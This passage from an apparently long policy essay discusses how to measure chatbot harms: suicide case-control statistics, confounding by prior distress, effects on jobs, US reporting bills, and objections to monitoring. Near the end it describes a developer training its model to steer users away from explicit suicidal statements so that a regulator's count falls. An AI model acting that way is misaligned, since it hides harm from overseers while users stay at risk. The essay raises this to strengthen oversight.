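Because suicide is rare, this is also close to a ratio of risks. In this example, heavy users die by suicide about 1.7 times as often as other people.

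Missing some of the heavy users could reverse the result. If investigators identified only half of the heavy users among the dead and coded the rest as "no", they would record heavy use in 15% of the deaths instead of 30%. The odds ratio would drop to 0.71, and chatbots would seem to protect people.

Small groups would also make the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an estimate of 1.71 runs from about 1.4 to 2.1. With 100 in each, it runs from 0.9 to 3.3, which is compatible with no difference. A county of 1.3 million people with the national suicide rate would have about 190 suicides a year, so one county could test the questions but would give only a rough answer.

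Ohio has offices that could run such a test. Franklin County's coroner has employed a specialist since 2021 who interviews the family and friends of people who died by suicide, according to The Ohio Newsroom's *How an Ohio coroner’s office is working to prevent suicide deaths* (2025), and Stark County has since hired one. Both counties could add questions about chatbots to the interviews they already conduct.

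National results would take much longer. States have four months to begin a record and until 16 months after the end of the year to complete it. If investigators began asking in January 2027, the first year's records would be due in April 2029. CDC didn't publish its report on 2022 deaths until 2025, and *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (2026) used records from 2020 and 2021. States could shorten the wait by publishing provisional counts of the answers about chatbots, as NCHS does for overdoses.

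### How distress could produce the same odds ratio

An odds ratio of 1.71 would not show that chatbots cause suicide. People already in severe distress may turn to a chatbot because they can't sleep or don't want to burden their friends. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which chatbots have no effect on anyone's risk of dying.

| | Suicides | Heavy users among them | Living people | Heavy users among them |
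|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely distressed beforehand | 600 | 228 (38%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |
| Others | 400 | 72 (18%) | 900 | 162 (18%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |

Among distressed people, those who died by suicide and those still living used chatbots equally, and the same was true among everyone else. Yet combining the two groups gives exactly the odds ratio of 1.71, because distress is more common among people who die by suicide and also leads to heavier chatbot use. Some evidence suggests that distress does come first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI.

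To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how distressed people were before they began using chatbots heavily. They could find earlier diagnoses, prescriptions and suicide attempts in medical records, and the start of heavy use in usage logs. If heavy users still died more often than people who had been equally distressed beforehand but used chatbots little, the case against chatbots would be much stronger. Researchers should not adjust for distress that appeared after heavy use began, because the chatbot may have caused it and the adjustment would then hide part of the harm.

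They could also compare each person's last month of life with earlier months, much as one team did with rofecoxib users. This controls for lasting differences between people, such as a long history of depression, but not for a crisis that began three weeks before the death and led the person to both the chatbot and suicide.

The national total provides another check. In the example, the 80% of people who are not heavy users account for 700 deaths. If heavy users had the same risk, they would account for 175 deaths rather than 300. The extra 125 are 12.5% of the total, and 12.5% of the 48,824 American suicides in 2024 is about 6,100 deaths a year. The national count fell slightly between 2023 and 2024. It should have shown an effect of that size unless the effect arrived very gradually or something else was preventing suicides at the same time. An odds ratio of 1.71 in a real study would therefore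 be a reason to suspect distress, before AI use, as the explanation.

A ratio of 1.2 is more plausible and harder to rule out. With the same level of heavy use, it would mean about 1,900 extra deaths a year, few enough to go unnoticed in the national total. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study would need to compare about 2,800 people who died by suicide with as many living people.

### When nearly everyone uses a chatbot

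OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the share who showed explicit signs of suicidal intent was still 0.15%, as in October 2025, that would be about 1.8 million people a week. As use spreads, people who never use a chatbot become a poor comparison group, because a growing share of them will be very old, very poor or firmly opposed to the technology. Researchers can still compare people who started at different times, people who use chatbots to different degrees, and people whose chatbot changed.

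Staggered adoption is most useful for measuring AI's effect on employment. Suppose early-adopting firms cut their yearly junior hiring from 100 people to 80, while similar firms that have not yet adopted AI cut theirs from 100 to 92. A general slump would explain a fall of eight, so the other 12 may be due to AI. The evidence is more convincing if hiring at the late adopters also drops when they start using AI, since a shift to remote work would not be expected to follow those dates. However, firms choose when to adopt, and a firm already planning to shrink may buy AI for that reason.

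Even when everyone uses AI, researchers can compare heavy users with light users. If two hours a day with a chatbot harms people, four hours should usually harm them more. But distress can also lead people to spend more time with chatbots, so a steady rise in harm with use is weaker evidence that chatbots are the cause than it would be for a medicine that a doctor prescribes in fixed doses.

A model change avoids part of this problem because the company picks the date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and said it gave fewer undesirable answers to people in crisis than GPT-4o. If the older model's answers had been harming people, emergency visits by heavy users should have fallen after the switch, compared with visits by light users. To check this, researchers would need to know which model each person used and when.

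Without such data, the dates of reported cases can be misleading. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reported cases and found that most of the harm began between April and September 2025. A change in a model could have caused this cluster, and the paper recommends that future monitoring follow model releases and updates. Heavy news coverage could also have produced it by prompting people to come forward. People harmed later may not have reported it yet, which would create a false decline like the one in provisional overdose counts.

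Randomized trials are the surest way to rule out distress as the explanation. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot expected to harm them, but a company could randomly choose which users first receive a new safeguard, such as a limit on long sessions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses delusions linked to chatbots, lists such limits among the measures that need testing. Detecting an effect on serious outcomes requires very large trials. If five in 1,000 people attempt suicide in a year and the safeguard prevents a fifth of those attempts, each group would need about 70,000 people. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with a billion users easily could.

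Some effects would escape all of these methods. If a heavy user stops visiting his friends, they lose company even if they have never used a chatbot. If AI weakens trust in everything people read online, it affects users and non-users alike. Comparing users with non-users would then understate the harm, so researchers would have to compare whole schools, towns or countries, or the same population before and after AI became widespread.

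### Proposals and pilots in 2025 and 2026

Most official plans concern jobs. The table gives the main American measures.

| Measure | What it collects or would collect | Who supplies it | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Quarterly reports on layoffs due to AI | Major companies and federal agencies, by law | In Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Use of AI by task and place, and how it changes | Companies and public bodies that volunteer | In the Senate |
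| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained or left unfilled because of AI | Firms with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded firms, by law | Passed in June 2026, awaiting signature |
| California's layoff notices | Written notice to workers when AI is responsible for a mass layoff | Employers, by law | Signed in September 2026 |
| California's AI-Unemployment Tracker | Trends in unemployment insurance claims | The state, from existing records | Announced by June 2026 |

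Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the first bill in 2025 (Maruccia, *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal*), and a House version followed in July 2026 (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). New York's version began as a plan to tax companies that replaced workers with AI, but its sponsor dropped the tax (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026). In August she was still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill. Hochul has until the end of the year to act on bills the legislature sends her (National Law Review, *Governor Hochul Re-Elected*, 2026).

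The layoff bills rely on employers to judge what caused a layoff, which is the hardest step, and employers have an interest in the answer. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame AI because that sounds modern, while one that has replaced workers with AI may prefer to say nothing. By July 2026, a private tracker called SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events covering more than 185,000 jobs, and AI or automation was cited as a contributing cause in 56% of the events.

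Layoff counts also miss the people most at risk. A graduate whom nobody hires has not been laid off and usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so she would not appear in California's tracker. New York's bill does better because it would require firms to report jobs they decided not to refill, but according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), this covers only positions that someone previously held. A growing firm that used AI instead of creating 50 new junior posts would have nothing to report.

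The Workforce Transparency Act looks more useful, despite being voluntary, because it would collect exposure data and leave the question of cause to researchers. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who co-wrote the payroll study, according to Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*. The companies' support is encouraging because they hold much of the data, but it may also reflect how little the bill would require of them. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that agencies could not hold a company's refusal to take part against it.

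A group of senators has also asked federal agencies to add questions about AI to their regular surveys. Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* lists the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of job openings and the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same people for years. This may be the best of the proposals because government statisticians run the surveys, which have baselines from long before ChatGPT. The surveys could also show what happened to young people who never got the job they trained for.

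Of these plans, a workforce hub at the Department of Labor comes closest to a national observatory. FedScoop described it as near launch. In March 2026 the White House recommended more federal tracking of how AI changes work, according to *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) by the law firm Sheppard. Neither plan covers mental health or loss of skill.

Proposals on mental health come mainly from researchers. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines, to cover psychological harm from AI. It also asks developers to give users and families an easy way to report harmful behaviour. Such a scheme would probably work well for distinctive harms. If a man comes to believe that a chatbot has chosen him to save the world, his family and doctor can see the connection. It would work badly for harms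 that resemble ordinary illness, as those of rofecoxib did.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) asks companies to place anonymized records of harm in secure repositories for independent researchers and health authorities. Its own researchers had to find volunteers willing to hand over their conversations, through channels with limited reach. The paper also asks companies to include borderline cases, in which the conversation looked worrying but no harm followed. Records of harmed users alone provide no comparison group. If 80% of harmed users had very long sessions, nobody could interpret that figure without knowing how common long sessions are among people who came to no harm.

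### Objections and replies

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some may stop if they think a researcher will read what they write. This is a serious objection to collecting conversations, but most of the comparisons above need only hours of use, dates and model versions. The NVDRS shows that an agency can handle painful information carefully. States remove names before sending records to CDC, CDC's public query page suppresses counts below ten, and only approved researchers can see individual cases.

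Strict anonymity, however, limits what researchers can learn. The Workforce Transparency Act would accept only aggregated data, which can show that AI use is growing among accountants in Ohio but not what happened to any accountant who used it. The Californian study of rofecoxib depended on linked records for each patient. For AI, a trusted body could link usage logs to health records inside a secure system and let researchers export only totals. Living users could consent to this, but families would have to decide for the dead. Some will refuse, perhaps most often when the conversations are most disturbing.

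Cost is a weaker objection, at least for suicide investigations. If the extra questions took 15 minutes for each of 48,824 suicides, the total would be about 12,200 hours, or a year's work for six full-time staff. Finding and interviewing living people for comparison would cost more per person, but a few thousand interviews would be enough.

Reading the records could also take less work. Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, note that past national reviews of coroners' reports in England and Wales depended on slow manual screening and coding. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) tested a language model on NVDRS narratives. For a newly added item, contact with legal professionals, model-assisted coding was about as good as fully manual coding. The same method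 could search older narratives for mentions of chatbots, but it would find only what investigators had recorded.

More monitoring will produce more false alarms, as it would for an agency watching 1,000 pairs of drugs and diseases. Counts of news reports would not be a better trigger for action. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching reports of chatbot harm to Americans in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but press attention probably also grew. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found that 71 news articles described only 36 separate cases.

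Agencies can limit false alarms by choosing a few outcomes in advance and checking each finding in a second set of data before acting on it. They should also look for benefits, which a system that records only injuries would miss. Some people in distress may be alive because a chatbot was available at three in the morning, and a warning that frightened such people away could do more harm than it prevented.

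Companies may also learn to improve the measure without reducing the harm. If regulators count conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent, a developer could train its model to change the subject before the user becomes explicit. The count would then fall without users being any safer. England's MRSA figures were credible because two other counts, which hospitals had less reason to manipulate, supported them. Regulators could similarly judge AI developers and employers partly by hospital, payroll and school records that they do not control.

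Penalties help only if they are large enough. New York's bill would fine a firm up to $500 a day for failing to report, or at most $182,500 a year, which a large company could easily afford. The Workforce Transparency Act would let the Labor Department seek a court order against a participant that knowingly misrepresented its data.

Finally, AI systems change faster than researchers can study them. By the time NVDRS records for 2027 are complete, developers will probably have replaced every model that the people in those records used. Slow studies therefore can't be used to decide whether a particular model should stay on sale. But some features, including long sessions, memory of past conversations and a tendency to flatter, last from one model to the next, so a study that records them can still apply to later products. Officials also need a faster data series alongside the slow records,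 or they could act on outdated data, as CDC did with its 2016 opioid guideline. For self-harm, emergency departments could provide that series if they started asking patients about chatbots.
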